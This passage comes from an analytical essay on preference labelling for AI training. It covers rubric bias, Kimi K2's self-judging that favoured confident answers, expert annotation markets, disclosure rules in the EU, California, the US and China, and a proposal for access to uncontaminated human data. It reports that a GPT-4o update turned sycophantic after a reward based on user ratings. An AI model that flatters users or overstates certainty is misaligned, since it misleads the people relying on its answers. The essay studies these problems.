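A long rubric can hide a value error. Suppose a rubric for an answer about eating meat has 22 equally weighted criteria, and only one requires acknowledging that people disagree. An answer that presents the matter as settled but meets every other criterion scores 95%. An answer that acknowledges the disagreement but omits two minor facts scores 91%. Training then favours the "settled" answer, even though an expert wrote a criterion against it. To prevent this, the criterion would have to count for more than the two facts combined.

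During training, a model usually applies the rubric. As in *Constitutional AI*, people write the criteria, but the scores are still AI feedback.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model gives a real case of almost the same bias as in the invented example. K2 judged its own answers against rubrics, some of which discouraged self-qualification and rewarded clear, single answers. Moonshot acknowledged that this could favour confident, assertive answers even to ambiguous or subjective questions. Because the bias came from the written criteria, more human effort spent on writing rubrics of this kind would have strengthened it.

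### Skill or values

There is fairly direct evidence that this spending improves models' skills. In a guide that EconoTimes cites, Mercor reported that experts prepared 1,928 tasks to further train a Qwen model. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt completion rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to 131. Mercor sells such tasks, but a gain of this size on separate tasks is hard to dismiss.

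There is much less evidence that the spending corrects models' values. According to Huxiu, leading labs work through fields in rough order of economic value, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science. HelpSteer3 has general, science, programming and multilingual categories, but none for ethics. Stumpers direct attention to tasks at which a model visibly fails, and a judge that prefers "settled" answers 54% of the time shows no visible failure.

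The way buyers measure success has the same effect. Huxiu reports that Chinese model developers now calculate the return on each purchase, partly by comparing models trained with and without the dataset. If a dataset brought the rate of "settled" answers back from 54% to 50%, this comparison would show no benefit unless the developer tested for that bias.

Some of the money goes towards models' behaviour. One worker in the ifeng feature judged whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate, OpenAI's contractors check for sycophancy, and Anthropic pays people to test for safety problems. Companies do not publish how they divide their spending, so the share for values could be larger than it looks. On the available evidence, though, the market mainly makes models better at paid work, and its growth is not a sign that developers are re-anchoring their models' values. Cost does not explain this, since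 the new collection and audit priced earlier at $222,000 a year would take about 0.02% of a $1 billion annotation budget.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The summary has to cover every stage of training, including alignment. In the template's section on synthetic data, a provider states whether it made or commissioned such data for training and identifies the models that generated it. This can reveal that one company's model learned from another's. But a provider does not have to state what share of its training data is synthetic, so a company whose labels all came from an AI judge could comply as fully as one whose labels all came from people. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have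 until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to train, test or fine-tune their systems. Among other things, they must state whether they used synthetic data, and they may explain why they needed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted documentation that describes their data by broad category. xAI instead sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law.

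In its 2024 profile for generative AI, which is voluntary guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests assessing the proportion of synthetic to non-synthetic training data to reduce the risk of model collapse. The profile sets no limit on that proportion and doesn't require anyone to report it.

China regulates annotation more directly. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider must write clear labelling rules, train its annotators, assess the quality of their work and check a sample of labels for accuracy. A 2024 technical standard added that a reviewer should approve every label concerning safety. A national standard on annotation security followed in 2025. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger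 part in annotation, including for instruction data and reinforcement learning. The call did not set a quota.

| Rule | Binding? | Minimum human share | New human labels for each model | Check of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Yes | No | No | No |
| AB 2013 | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST profile | No | No, but suggests measuring the proportion | No | No specific check of AI feedback |
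| China's 2023 measures | Yes | No | No | Yes, on a sample |

China's requirement is the closest to an audit, but its purpose is to check labels against the provider's own labelling rules, which must follow Chinese law and official values. If those rules favoured "settled" answers, labels that favoured such answers would pass. An anchor sample would at least show whether people outside the company judged differently.

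### A right to uncontaminated human data

These disclosure rules do not give developers access to human-generated data they lack. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should provide that access. They are concerned about model collapse, which they illustrate with a population in which 1% of people wear red hats. As models train on one another's output, the red hats gradually disappear from the data.

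In their view, this gives established companies two advantages. Those that gathered data before generative AI spread in 2022 have a supply that newcomers cannot reproduce. They also have millions of users who rate answers for free. A newcomer needs users to improve its model, but it will struggle to attract them until the model is better.

Burden and colleagues find existing law poorly suited to the problem. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would have to show that the data holder dominates a market, that withholding the data shuts out competitors, and that the holder has no good justification, such as privacy or copyright. Germany adopted a rule aimed at digital data access in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. Young companies that depend on investors rarely want to spend years suing much larger ones. The data-quality duties in Article 10 of the AI Act fall on developers, not on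 those who hold the data.

They propose instead that holders of large uncontaminated datasets should have to share them for reasonable compensation. A trustee, perhaps an international organisation, would store data from before 2022 and add later material it could verify. If data were too sensitive to copy, developers could use federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stay with their holder. Large platforms would also have to let rival assistants reach their users, so that newcomers could collect their own feedback.

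Burden and colleagues raise some of the objections themselves. A central store would be a serious privacy risk and an attractive target for hackers, or for anyone who wanted to secretly corrupt the data. The trustee would have to remain honest, independent and well funded for decades. The compensation is also awkward, because the companies that have produced the most synthetic text would collect fees for access to the data that predates it.

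The strength of the case depends on how harmful contamination is. In the red-hat example, model output replaces the original data, but degradation is much milder if the old data stay in the mixture. A newcomer with no old data of its own has more reason to worry, although it can get some from public archives and existing open datasets.

The proposal would help less with errors in a model's values than its name suggests. Text from before 2022 contains no comparisons of a new assistant's answers. Access to users would provide such comparisons, but user ratings, even in enormous numbers, can make a model's values worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it sycophantic. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A newcomer would need the right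 to ask a chosen group of people a careful question, which no data holder can provide by opening its archives.

### Incentives for and against adoption

Developers have some commercial reasons to use human labels and record where they came from. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of service can restrict the commercial use of preference datasets labelled by GPT-4. NVIDIA avoided ChatGPT's answers even in the conversations leading up to each comparison. A company with poor records might discover such a restriction only after training a product on the data. Records also help buyers identify bad suppliers. Huxiu reports that some Chinese developers have blacklisted suppliers whose data they found in disorder.

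Commercial secrecy discourages disclosure. According to ChinaTalk, US labs may pay four or five times as much for a product that the supplier agrees not to sell to anyone else. A company paying this premium will not want to publish a description that helps competitors commission something similar. Secrecy also extends down the supply chain. Workers in the ifeng feature knew their projects only by code names and did not know who the customer was, which makes it hard for them to warn a developer that its instructions are biased.

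Detailed records can also leak. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses a breach at Mercor in the spring of 2026, after which Meta paused its work with the company. A record that links a named person to thousands of moral judgments would be especially sensitive. A developer can reduce the risk by storing codes instead of names and leaving the key with the supplier, but then it depends on the supplier to keep the key.

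Data suppliers have a financial incentive to sell synthetic data and to resell datasets. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the supplier Micro1 is improving its margins by generating data automatically and keeps 80% to 90% of the revenue from datasets it can sell to several customers. New human preferences about one company's latest model offer neither advantage, because they require new work each time and are of little use to other developers.

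Speed matters to developers too. ChinaTalk notes that training data lose value as models improve, so buyers want them immediately and suppliers want to sell them widely and quickly. An anchor sample adds a step before release. If the judge passes, the developer has nothing new to sell. If it fails, the developer has to relabel data or delay, while a competitor that never measured the same bias can release its model on time.

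Customers could change some of these incentives without a new law. Model developers provide nine tenths of Mercor's revenue, so a few of them could require every supplier to deliver a coded identity, a date and the instructions used with each label. They could also pay each supplier to repeat a small set of contested comparisons, unchanged, in every contract. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, which would give them less power to demand these terms.
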